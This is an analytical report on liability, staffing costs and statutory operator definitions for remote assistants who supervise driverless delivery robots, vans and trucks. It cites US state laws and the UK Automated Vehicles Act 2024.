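The cyclist could also lose both claims. The company could answer the negligence claim by denying that the assistant had any role in safety, and the product claim by showing that the software followed a reasonable design and that the assistant's approval was the mistake. Koopman calls this "accountability laundering". *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses a similar name for the moral wrong of bringing technology into one's decisions and thereby obscuring who is responsible for the results.

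Koopman, who notes that he is not a lawyer, probably goes too far when he describes companies as immune to negligence claims over their technology. A job title does not decide whether someone owes a duty of care. A road worker who waves a car into the path of a lorry can be careless without driving either vehicle, and a court could reason the same way about a remote assistant. A company can also be negligent in its own right, for example by putting a van on the road before it is ready.

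State law may be a bigger obstacle to the claim than job titles. Susanna Gallun, an attorney and transport researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Yoshida that traditional employer liability would cover a remote operator's negligence. But some states define the automated driving system as the driver, which leaves the legal status of remote assistance unclear. Alabama, by contrast, expressly treats a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its operator.

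The robotaxi company Cruise took the position that its vehicles owed a duty of care to other road users, according to law professor William H. Widen in the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*. Widen and Koopman want legislatures to make this the general rule. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose a legal category called the "computer driver". Because software cannot pay damages, the manufacturer would pay when its computer driver was negligent.

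Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, would let a jury find negligence whenever the computer driver took less care than an attentive, unimpaired person would have taken in similar circumstances. An injured cyclist would have to show what the delivery van did wrong, but not which line of code caused the error. The manufacturer could still argue that the cyclist had also been careless. If the software handed control to a human driver, she could not share the blame for a crash that happened within a certain period after the handover.

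Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, extends the rule to bad advice. The manufacturer would be liable because its software accepted the advice. If the software could not handle a situation, it would have to hand full responsibility to a qualified human driver, so that one of them was always in charge. The cyclist would not need to find out whether the assistant or the planning software made the mistake. In a delivery business, however, the developer might have to pay for errors by assistants hired by a separate fleet operator, so it would presumably demand a say in their training and workload.

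Reason Foundation, a US think tank, opposes a Missouri bill that would assign liability for both product defects and negligent operation. Its *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that the change is premature and unnecessary for safety.

The computer driver rule would also leave some victims without compensation. For example, the manufacturer would owe a cyclist nothing if a careful human driver would have hit him too. *Liability for Robots* sets out a regime that would cover such victims, called *manufacturer residual liability*. Operators and victims would be subject to negligence rules, and the manufacturer would pay for accidents in which nobody was negligent.

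### Gaps, crumple zones and control

Compensation is only part of the dispute, because the assistant may lose her job or reputation even if someone else pays. Three ideas from philosophy and social science can help us judge whether she deserves blame.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually predict its behaviour. But a machine that learns from experience may come to follow rules that nobody wrote, and then neither its maker nor its operator can foresee what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

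Suppose the van's software has learned to drive faster after an approval, which its developer could not have foreseen and the assistant could not have known. If the extra speed causes the crash, there is a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. But if the cyclist was in plain view when the assistant approved the path, she had the relevant facts and made a choice, so at least part of the gap disappears. When a company merely denies that she has a role in safety, the gap comes from its description of her job rather than from the difficulty of predicting a machine.

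The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had the opposite worry, that the nearest human operator takes the blame when technology she has little control over fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that she protects the technology rather than the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and much of the blame fell on them.

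A remote assistant may see a blurred image, with a path drawn over it by software that has missed a cyclist. In Koopman's invented example, the assistant is also tired and poorly trained, and faces a reprimand if she doesn't respond before a call-centre timer runs out. After a crash, a log could show her name, the time and her approval, so investigators might find her mistake in minutes but need months to explain why the software failed to brake.

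Koopman strongly advises against a system in which assistants take the blame, and doubts that blaming "semi-disposable remote assistants" would make roads safer. But in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) would still hold an assistant and her employer accountable in situations where a human operator would be, but only to the extent that they avoidably contributed to the harm.

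Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what control people need if they are to remain responsible. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) took its central phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They argued that a system can lack meaningful human control even if a person takes part in its decisions, and set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
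- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The people who run the van presumably want it to yield to cyclists. If the display cuts off the far end of the oncoming lane, or the timer makes assistants afraid to look twice, the van and its assistant may not respond to that reason, in which case tracking fails even though a human approved the path.

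Tracing responsibility to the assistant also fails if nobody has taught her how the van behaves after an approval, or if her employer has assured her that she has no responsibility for safety. It may still succeed for a manager who understands the system and chose the display and the timer. Investigators therefore have a reason to look beyond the assistant. Tracing is less useful for deciding who should pay, because the manager may have no more money than the assistant.

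The worry about unpaid victims and the worry about scapegoats can therefore support different rules. The cyclist may get nothing if the law holds nobody liable. But holding only the assistant liable may punish someone who could not have prevented the crash, and it would still leave him mostly unpaid because the assistant has few assets.

### Whether her employer can answer for her

Vicarious liability looks like a way out, because the cyclist can collect from a company while the assistant keeps her savings. But it does not help him if she did nothing wrong:

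| Cause of the crash | Is the employer liable for her negligence? | What else could the cyclist claim? |
|---|---|---|
| She approved the path without looking, with the cyclist in plain view | Yes | A product claim, if the van should have braked |
| The display hid the cyclist and she had no reason to suspect it | No | Negligence or a product claim over the display |
| The software left the path she had carefully approved | No | A product claim against the developer |
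| Nobody was negligent and nothing was defective | No | Damages only under strict or residual liability |

Even if a remote assistant did not look, a cyclist's vicarious liability claim against her employer can succeed only if she owed the cyclist a duty of care. If a court accepts that assistants have no role in safety, she has broken no duty and her employer is not vicariously liable. A rule that makes the fleet operator or developer liable whatever she did would avoid this dispute about her role.

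Outsourcing causes another difficulty. If the assistant works for a contractor, the fleet operator can argue that it never employed her, and the contractor may have little money. Koopman wants companies to answer for remote operators whether or not they employ them directly. Even if her employer pays the damages, it can still dismiss her or blame her in public, so she also needs an investigation that examines the display, the timer and the staffing as closely as her click.

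Criminal responsibility is harder to assign because an employer cannot serve a worker's prison sentence. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that a company can receive a traffic ticket whatever its state of mind. In California, however, homicide offences above criminal negligence require a guilty mind in a particular defendant, and an assistant who honestly misread a poor image would not have one. She could still face a charge based on negligence, while the people who designed her job might be too indirectly involved in the crash for a prosecutor to charge.

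A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 gives some reason to expect this. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors charged the driver. They did not charge Uber, and *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes that to insufficient evidence. The driver could have prevented the crash by paying attention. Her job was to watch the road and she could brake, so she had a weaker case for leniency than a remote assistant who sees the scene for a few seconds.

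If a remote assistant is in another country, police may be unable to give her a sobriety test, and a prosecutor might need to have her extradited. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) compares the rules that Singapore, France and the UK have developed for criminal liability when an automated system causes harm. A manager who gives assistants four seconds to answer each request may deserve more blame than any of them, but under an ordinary negligence offence, a prosecutor would still have to connect that policy to the death of a particular cyclist.

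## What supervision adds to the price of a delivery

Fleet operators rush their remote assistants, and give each of them many vehicles, to save on wages. That saving is also the main reason to take the driver out of a delivery vehicle. If a company pays someone in an office to watch each vehicle, most of the saving disappears. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, points out that one remote operator per vehicle is cheaper than a driver on board only if the operator's wage is lower. According to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can’t quit humans*, the investment case also weakens if someone has to be paid to sit in each truck. In 2025 Aurora, a US developer of driverless trucks, moved an observer into the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for it.

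Supervision adds most to the price of small orders. A courier's van may carry a hundred parcels, so the price of each parcel covers only a small part of the day's wage. If a sidewalk robot carries one order at a time, the price of that order has to cover the full cost of supervising the trip.

### One hundred robots

Suppose a sidewalk robot makes two deliveries an hour and a supervisor costs $24 an hour (both figures are invented). If each robot has its own supervisor, supervision costs $12 per delivery, which may be as much as the price of the meal being delivered.

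Now suppose each robot needs one minute of help in every 15 and can be left alone for the other 14. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can handle:

vehicles per person = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

Here that is 14 ÷ 1 + 1, or 15 robots, counting the one she is helping while the other 14 drive. The fleet needs about 6.7 people, and the cost falls to $0.80 a delivery.

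This only works if each robot calls just as she finishes with the one before. Real calls bunch together, so robots sometimes queue even when there are enough staff on average. Call centres estimate the queue with the Erlang C formula from 1917, which Goodall applied to automated vehicles. It uses the number of staff and the workload to calculate the probability that a caller finds everyone busy. The average wait is that probability multiplied by the average length of a call and divided by the average number of spare staff.

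The 100 robots make 400 one-minute calls an hour, which is enough work for 6.7 people. Eight supervisors leave 1.3 to spare, and 53% of calls have to wait because everyone is busy. The average wait across all calls is therefore 0.53 ÷ 1.3 minutes, or 24 seconds. With ten supervisors, 17% of calls have to wait and the average falls to about 3 seconds.

| Supervisors | Cost per delivery | Share of time spent helping | Average wait |
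|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $0.84 | 95% | 2 min 35 s |
| 8 | $0.96 | 83% | 24 s |
| 9 | $1.08 | 74% | 8 s |
| 10 | $1.20 | 67% | 3 s |

These averages include calls that someone answers immediately. With eight supervisors, a robot that has to queue waits 45 seconds on average. The formula slightly overstates the delay, because a robot that is already waiting cannot make a second call.

The result depends heavily on the one minute of help, which has to include the time a supervisor needs to understand the situation. If that adds a second minute, the fan-out drops from 15 robots to 7.5 and the fleet needs at least 13 people. *What is worse than a back seat driver* reports that some commercial models have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. By the formula, that is possible only if each vehicle needs less than a minute's help in every half hour and the supervisor never takes a break. The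 paper warns that divided attention and unreliable data links reduce a remote operator's ability to intervene in time.

The price also covers only responding to requests from the robots. The eight people are what Koopman calls deciders, and nobody watches the robots that have not sent a request. An operator that wants someone to notice a robot heading the wrong way has to pay for continuous attention, which brings the cost back towards $12.

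### When every vehicle calls at once

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently, which isn't true during a power cut or a storm. If all 100 robots call in the same minute and ten supervisors take a minute over each, the last robots wait nine minutes and may need help again at the next corner. If each robot needs one minute of help in every three while the trouble lasts, the fan-out falls to three robots per supervisor, and ten people can keep only about 30 robots working. Keeping 33 people on duty every day in case this happens would cost $4 a delivery.

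On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. In a filing with the California regulator, Waymo explains that a car waits until an assistant has dealt with its request. Cars therefore stood still in streets that were already jammed.

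According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed 40 minutes. Waymo reported in its filing that only 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so SFCTA may have counted some cars more than once. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

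The calls also depended on one another. A post from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. Answering calls in the order they arrived could use up an assistant's time on a car that was still blocked.

The effect of a surge in requests for remote help depends on its cause. In one scenario in Goodall's 2020 paper, a terrorist attack put an extra million automated vehicles on US roads, each requesting help at its usual rate. The average wait was only 8 seconds even at the busiest hour of the night shift, because one national pool of operators shared the extra calls. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considers a city where every moving vehicle needs a remote driver at once. Boston alone would need 147,000 remote drivers. Goodall had estimated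 that 19,072 operators could support all US driving in normal times, with only about a quarter of them on shift.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) worked out how to staff a centre when tasks arrive in batches. Each request from a vehicle creates many tasks at once, because software simulates different ways the scene ahead could develop and remote workers choose a response to each. The researchers modelled the centre as a reservoir, with each request suddenly adding a large amount of work and the staff draining it steadily. They then calculated how many workers would keep the chance of overflow to one in a thousand. They assumed one minute per task and took the rate of requests from test reports that GM Cruise and Waymo filed in California for 2018.

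Doubling the number of requests in each batch exactly doubled the staff required. More frequent requests required a smaller proportional increase. Los Angeles has about 2.1 times the yearly mileage of Minneapolis but needed only 1.8 times the staff. A manager who treats batches as a faster stream of single requests will therefore hire too few people.

Their formula for the simplest case shows why. Suppose the robots' 400 calls an hour arrive in groups of ten. The average number of robots needing help at any moment is still 6.7, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number swings around its average, rises from 2.6 to 6.1. To cover swings of two standard deviations, the operator needs about 19 people instead of 12, which raises the cost from $1.44 to $2.28 a delivery. A citywide blackout is worse than a random group of ten. Daw and colleagues mention bursts of vehicles only as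 another possible source of batches.

A delivery fleet operator has cheaper ways to prepare for a surge in requests for help than paying people to sit idle. The developer can change the software so that fewer vehicles need help, as Waymo did after the blackout by giving its cars information about power cuts. The operator can also tell its vehicles to park, which is easier when they carry groceries rather than passengers. But the vehicles need somewhere safe to stop, and the operator has to give the order early.

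### Published estimates, newest first

*Automated road transport systems* (2025), a cost model from the French transport ministry's DGITM, is unusually detailed about supervisors. It covers passenger services, but most of its costs would also apply to vans. It compares a fleet of ten automated vehicles with the same service using drivers. A driver costs €40,000 a year. An hour of a remote operator's time costs 25% more than a driver's, and an hour of a field worker's time, spent going out to stuck vehicles, costs 50% more. Each post needs three people to cover the service hours.

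For cars, the automated service cost 172% more than the one with drivers when each vehicle had its own remote operator and field worker. With four vehicles for each remote operator and each field worker, it cost 2% less, and with ten it cost 37% less. The ministry estimates that one person can handle at most five to nine vehicles, so the 37% saving is probably too optimistic. Field workers affect the price as much as remote operators do. If a remote operator handles ten cars but each car still needs its own field worker, the service costs 72% more than with drivers.

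A second version of the model bases staffing on how often the automation fails. With a failure rate of one an hour and a very strict limit on interruptions, ten shuttles need four remote operators and three field workers, and the automated service costs 28% more. With a tenth of the failures and a slightly looser limit, they need only two remote operators and one field worker, and the service costs 10% less. A further hundredfold improvement in reliability saves no more staff, because the ministry requires at least two remote operators, one to mind the fleet while the other helps a vehicle. Sharing the field crew with other services doubles the saving to 20%. A small delivery fleet would face the same two-operator minimum.

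Equipment costs less than wages for a heavy truck. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) puts the extra cost of an automated truck at $40,000, and one of its comparisons gives such trucks a working life of five years instead of eleven because the technology becomes outdated quickly. Even over five years, the equipment costs only $8,000 a year. A driver working 2,000 hours a year costs $42,000 at the median pay of $21 an hour that Goodall quotes for US truck drivers. Saving that wage would therefore cover the equipment and part of a supervisor's pay, but not a full-time supervisor for each truck.

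If people drive the trucks remotely, sharing drivers is harder, because a moving truck needs one person's full attention. The saving comes from having drivers operate other trucks while one is loading or unloading. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated a day of freight trips in the Dutch province of South Holland. Each truck joined a queue for a remote driver when it was ready to leave and released the driver at the end of the trip. The fleet never needed more than 0.6 drivers per truck to avoid all delay, and 0.4 were enough if small delays were acceptable.

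Madadi and colleagues conclude that if remote drivers earn the same as drivers on board, labour costs would fall by at least 40% without delays and by up to 60% with them. With the 25% higher wage in the French model, the savings shrink to 25% and 50%. The simulation leaves out truck drivers' tasks other than driving, so someone at the dock may still have to check the load and sign for it.

Driverless trucks are also not limited by a driver's working hours. *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2023) models trucks that drive themselves between transfer hubs. With 100 automated trucks and 6,842 loads, the total distance fell by 13.0% because the trucks could work through the night and did not have to return home. Including the lower cost of labour brought the saving to 25.2%. About half of the benefit came from better use of the trucks, but a fleet that runs at night also needs supervisors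 at night.

The oldest estimate is for small delivery vehicles in China. *Autonomous Last-mile Delivery Vehicles in Complex Traffic Environments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the system of the online retailer JD.com. A courier earned almost $20,000 a year and delivered 110 parcels a day, at a cost of nearly $0.50 per parcel. The company expected automated vehicles to cut that cost by about 22%, or 11 cents, if each vehicle delivered 60 parcels a day.

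That leaves little room for the cost of supervision. A supervisor on a courier's pay who looked after one vehicle would cost about 91 cents a parcel, nearly twice as much as the courier. She would have to handle at least two vehicles before her wage alone cost less per parcel than the courier's, and about ten to bring it down to 9 cents. A business that already delivers cheaply needs each supervisor to handle more vehicles than a business in a high-wage city does.

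### Cheaper workers and shared workers

A company can also pay less for each hour of supervision. Goodall found a call-centre company that charged $22 to $28 an hour for a dedicated worker in North America and $8 to $15 elsewhere. If each worker supervised one truck, the North American worker would cost more than the driver she replaced, who was paid $21 an hour, while the worker elsewhere would save at least $6 an hour. The comparison makes the driver look a little cheaper than she is, because her pay excludes the overheads that are included in the call centre's price.

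Moving the job abroad saves much less per delivery once supervisors share vehicles. If the eight supervisors of the 100 robots cost $12 an hour instead of $24, supervision falls from $0.96 to $0.48 per delivery, while sharing had already saved $11.04. Still, 48 cents may be a good part of the profit on a small order. The operator could instead hire 16 foreign supervisors for the price of eight local ones, so that robots would hardly ever wait.

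Jobs that tolerate more delay are easier to move abroad. In the studies that Goodall reviews, remote drivers begin to perform worse when the delay exceeds somewhere between 0.17 and 0.7 seconds. A van at 30 miles an hour covers about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds. An assistant who advises a stopped vehicle can tolerate more delay. Even so, some steering has gone abroad, with people in Mexico City helping to reposition a small fleet of electric scooters in Atlanta. A 2026 report by US Senator Markey's office found that Waymo was the only major company using remote assistants overseas, in the Philippines, and warned of risks to safety, security and privacy. A fleet operator that has to pay for secure offices and backup links overseas will save less than the difference in hourly rates.

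An outside contractor can save money in a different way, by serving several fleets with one pool of workers. Ten separate fleets like the one in the example would need 80 supervisors in total for an average wait of 24 seconds. A contractor that pooled the supervisors could handle all 1,000 robots with 70 of them and an average wait of 11 seconds. The advantage shrinks if all ten fleets work in the same city, since one storm would bring calls from all of them at once.

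A contractor with few assets can also bid low because it could never pay for a large loss, but the low price helps the fleet operator only if the operator is not liable for the contractor's mistakes. Waymo's assistants worked for Cognizant, an IT company, when an Irish Times columnist asked who would be accountable. Waymo replied that it would be responsible for "the liability imposed on it by law", which leaves open how liability would be divided between the two companies.

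### Damages, premiums and delay

The operator's costs include expected damages as well as wages. Each additional supervisor for the 100 robots costs $24 an hour, or 12 cents a delivery, and is worth hiring if she prevents more than 12 cents a delivery in losses that the operator would have to pay for. If the expected loss is $2 a delivery, as in the earlier liability example, she only has to prevent more than 6% of it. But a slow, light robot might cause just 10 cents of expected harm per delivery, in which case she would cost more than she saved even if she prevented every crash. Liability is therefore more likely to justify hiring supervisors for vans and trucks than for sidewalk robots.

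Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a regular bill. If a robot makes 6,000 deliveries a year and its annual premium is $600, insurance adds 10 cents to the cost of each delivery. As with the pre-trip check in the liability example, the premium gives the operator a reason to hire more people only if the insurer charges less when more people are on duty.

Waiting also costs the operator money, and it can delay other people. Going from eight supervisors to ten costs $48 an hour and cuts the robots' combined waiting time by about 2.3 hours in each hour. If an idle robot costs its operator $5 an hour, the two extra supervisors save less than $12 an hour, so the operator will stay with eight. A robot that waits in front of a wheelchair ramp also holds up the person who cannot get past, just as the stalled robotaxis delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes. These delays affect the operator's decision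 only if they could lead to fines, damages or the loss of its permit.

### What a passenger adds for nothing

When a car relies on a passenger to take over, the company pays no wage for supervision, but the passenger has to stay alert when she could otherwise sleep or work. If being free to do so on a half-hour journey would be worth $10 to her, supervision costs her $10 on top of the fare. That is similar to the $12 a delivery for a robot's supervisor, but it doesn't appear in any company's accounts. She may accept it because she wanted to travel anyway.

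With passengers, there is also a potential helper in every extra car. In a blackout, a hundred passengers could drive a hundred cars through junctions where the traffic lights are out, without waiting for a remote operator. That works only if the passengers have controls and can drive. Otherwise the company has to pay for help from a control room, as a delivery fleet always does.

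## Who road law names as the operator

Lawmakers decide who is responsible when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule, and many statutes do this by defining an "operator", which may be a company, a worker or even the driving software. A statute may name an operator for one purpose only, so the operator held responsible when a vehicle runs a red light is not always the one who must compensate an injured cyclist.

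### Sidewalk robots

US state laws on personal delivery devices deal directly with cases such as a robot crossing a street against the signal while bringing a customer's lunch, because legislators knew nobody would be aboard.

A customer does not become the operator merely by placing an order. Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Personal Delivery Device* (2019), a person is not the operator solely because he or she "requests a delivery or service provided by the device" or dispatches it. The Arizona Legislature's *Operator* has almost the same wording, and the Washington State Legislature's *Definitions* (2019) makes similar exceptions. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *"Personal delivery device operator" defined* also excludes people who only receive the goods or only store, charge or maintain the robot. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2020)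 has no such list, but it requires the operator to be an agent of a business, which a customer is not.

The states disagree about who the operator is instead:

| State | Operator | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Arizona | The business, unless its agent acts outside the job | Be able to monitor the robot or physically control it |
| Nevada | Whichever person or entity controls or monitors the robot | Control or monitor, if the operator is a person |
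| Washington | An employee or agent of the business | Be able to control or monitor the robot |
| North Carolina | An agent of the business, aged 16 or older | Have the job of monitoring and operating the robot |

In Texas and Arizona, only a business may run a robot, and that business is the operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic laws". This tells police who is responsible if a robot crosses against the signal, but an injured pedestrian still has to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law. Texas also requires the business to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. That minimum would cover half of the $200,000 crash in the earlier example.

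The exception for agents works much like vicarious liability. The business remains the operator if a remote worker misreads the signal during her shift, but she becomes the operator if she borrows the robot to carry a parcel to a friend. The case is harder if she takes manual control against company policy because she is behind on her deliveries. She is still doing the company's work, so a court would probably treat the business as the operator.

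Washington's definition of an operator covers any employee or agent who "has the capability to control or monitor" the robot. That works well if each robot has its own supervisor, but if ten supervisors share 100 robots, as in the staffing example, all ten qualify as the operator of every robot. North Carolina defines the operator as the agent "charged with the responsibility of monitoring and operating" the robot, so a work roster could identify that person. But if requests for help go to whichever supervisor is free, a robot that never requested help may have had no particular person in charge of it. Whoever counts as the operator, other provisions can still put the penalty on the employer.

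Nevada defines the operator by conduct, as someone who "exercises control or monitoring" over the robot's operation and navigation. A customer who tracks her lunch delivery on an app is monitoring the robot in the everyday sense, and she has done more than request the delivery. A court probably would not call her the operator, but in Texas the question would not arise, because the operator must be a business or its agent.

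None of the five definitions requires one person for each robot. Washington comes closest to requiring active oversight, because its definition includes "the support and supervision" of a remote operator. That definition covers robots that weigh less than 120 pounds empty and travel at no more than six miles an hour. Texas and Arizona require only that a human agent be able to monitor or control the robot. A business can therefore meet that condition by having someone on standby, even if that person learns of a red light only after the robot has crossed.

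### Vans and trucks in the United States

Delivery vans and trucks usually fall under a state's general law on automated vehicles, and the operator varies by state. In Florida, the automated driving system itself is the operator while it is engaged, so no human is treated as the driver, but software cannot pay a fine. A 2017 Texas law names the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, but only for compliance with traffic law. North Carolina holds the registered owner of a fully autonomous vehicle responsible for moving violations. In Georgia, the operator includes anyone who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to travel with the system engaged.

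Under the Texas rule, a contract between two companies could determine who answers to the police. A developer that keeps ownership of its software and leases it to a fleet may be the operator, but if the fleet buys the system outright, the company running the fleet becomes the operator instead. North Carolina's rule is easier to apply, because an officer can look up the number plate. Georgia's rule fits the company that dispatches the van, though someone could argue that the customer caused the trip by ordering the goods. The robot statutes expressly rule out that argument.

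A state may also name different operators for different machines. In North Carolina, the legal operator of a sidewalk robot is a worker, while the operator of a driverless van is its registered owner. In Texas, the robot's operator is the business and the van's operator is the owner of its software. A company that uses a driverless van to carry robots to a neighbourhood could therefore have two legal operators on one delivery round.

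Alabama treats the person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its operator. That makes sense for a remote driver, but it does not settle whether a remote assistant counts as the operator.

California's rules focus on the developer. Before 2026, they excluded automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds. On April 28, the state's motor vehicle department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that companies could test and deploy these heavier vehicles for freight. The law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the rules also impose stricter requirements on all manufacturers, including a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

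Under California's old rules, police in San Bruno stopped an automated vehicle after an illegal U-turn but issued no citation because it had no human driver, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Officers can now send a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that the manufacturer must tell the DMV about the notice within 72 hours, or within 24 if the violation endangered people. California law counts a company that fits automated driving technology to someone else's vehicle as a manufacturer. If a haulage firm runs trucks with a developer's system, the notice should therefore go to the developer, even if the firm chose the route.

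The new rules also cover control-room staff and distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. Land Line lists licence qualifications, permits and training among the requirements for remote staff. Companies must provide emergency crews with a two-way link and respond within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an area, the manufacturer must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes.

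A 30-second limit is hard to meet for a control room staffed at the lowest cost. In the earlier example, 100 vehicles together make 400 one-minute calls an hour. If emergency crews joined the same queue, about 27% of callers would wait longer than 30 seconds with eight supervisors, and about 3% with ten. A fleet operator could avoid most of these delays for emergency crews by giving them their own line or answering their calls first, but during a blackout even a separate line may need more staff.

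In California, autonomous heavy trucks must be tested with a safety driver and then without one before they can be used commercially. FreightWaves reports that they must complete 500,000 test miles before deployment, 100,000 of them in California, compared with 50,000 miles per phase for light vehicles. Ariel Wolf, a lawyer, told FreightWaves that at least 26 other states have less prescriptive rules.

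Two developers, Aurora and Kodiak, received the first permits in August 2026. Their trucks still need a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Dnistran in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*. They can use roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less only on a direct route between destinations, such as on the way to a warehouse, so they cannot practise on residential streets.

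The rules may not last in their present form. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have sued the department (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). The union wants the court to have the rules repealed, and the department issued the first permits only days after the suit (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

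Federal law could reduce the differences between states. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2025, would let trucks with Level 4 or Level 5 automation cross state lines with nobody aboard. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes an executive branch plan to move automated vehicles, including commercial trucks, from limited deployments towards wider use. Even if federal law allowed trucks to operate without a driver, state liability law would still determine who pays for a crash unless Congress overrode that too.

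### Britain's two responsible companies

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the driver's work between two organisations. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer, which must ensure that the vehicle can keep driving safely and legally. A vehicle that travels with no responsible person inside also needs a licensed no-user-in-charge operator, which has general responsibility for the "detection of, and response to, problems" during the journey.

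The official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* compare this operator to a bus operator. It has to know where its vehicles are, maintain them and insure them. The notes mention vehicles that carry only freight.

In the example of the empty van that opens this report, the developer would answer for how the van drove towards the cyclist. The operator would answer if nobody noticed that the van had stopped, or if it blocked the lane for an hour. Some failures involve both. In *Driverless trucks and vans*, the law firm Weightmans gives the example of a delivery van with mud on a sensor. The operator should have cleaned the sensor, but the developer may have to explain why the software kept driving.

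A user-in-charge is a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it while it drives itself. She is immune from prosecution for how it drives, with some exceptions. For example, she becomes responsible again if she does not take over in time when the vehicle asks her to. She also keeps duties such as checking the load. A remote worker is not in the vehicle, so he cannot be a user-in-charge and does not get this immunity.

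The Act also limits how far a company can rely on a human to make a van safe. A vehicle does not travel "autonomously" if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. The government therefore cannot authorise a van as self-driving if it is safe only while a worker watches a video feed, ready to stop it. The operator can still hire remote assistants to help the software, but the software must be able to drive safely without constant monitoring.

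If a driverless van runs a red light, the regulator asks whether a human driver would have committed an offence by doing the same. No one has to prove the hypothetical driver's state of mind. The regulator can then impose fines, order improvements or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. Regulations may require each company to nominate a person who consents to take responsibility for the information it gives the government. That person is not responsible for the driving.

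### Using a vehicle without a driver or a licence

*Criminal liability for vehicle use*, the part of the Act that deals with offences, applies to companies that skip this system. It covers anyone who uses a driverless vehicle on a public road without an authorised self-driving feature and a licensed operator, or who "causes or permits" another person to do so. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, rising to five years if the vehicle seriously injures someone and to life if it kills someone. In a fatal case, prosecutors would have to show only that someone used the vehicle unlawfully and that it caused the death, not that it drove badly.

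This could apply to more than the fleet operator. A shop that hires an unlicensed company to deliver its goods has arguably caused the company to use the van. The shop would have a defence if it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the journey was unlicensed. The same defence should protect nearly every customer, even if a prosecutor could argue that ordering groceries causes a van to travel.

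The wording seems to leave a gap for remote driving. The offence applies only when no individual is controlling the vehicle or in a position to control it. The user-in-charge must be in the vehicle, but this provision does not specify where the individual must be. A company might therefore argue that the offence does not cover an unauthorised van while a remote driver is ready at the controls.

As of June 12, 2026, the provisions on developers, operator licensing, users-in-charge and unsupervised use had not come into force. Two smaller changes took effect on January 1. They extended to software the existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts.

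Passenger services are further ahead. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* (2026) records that most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15. A pilot scheme for taxi and bus services opened for applications a week later, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, but the scheme does not cover grocery vans.

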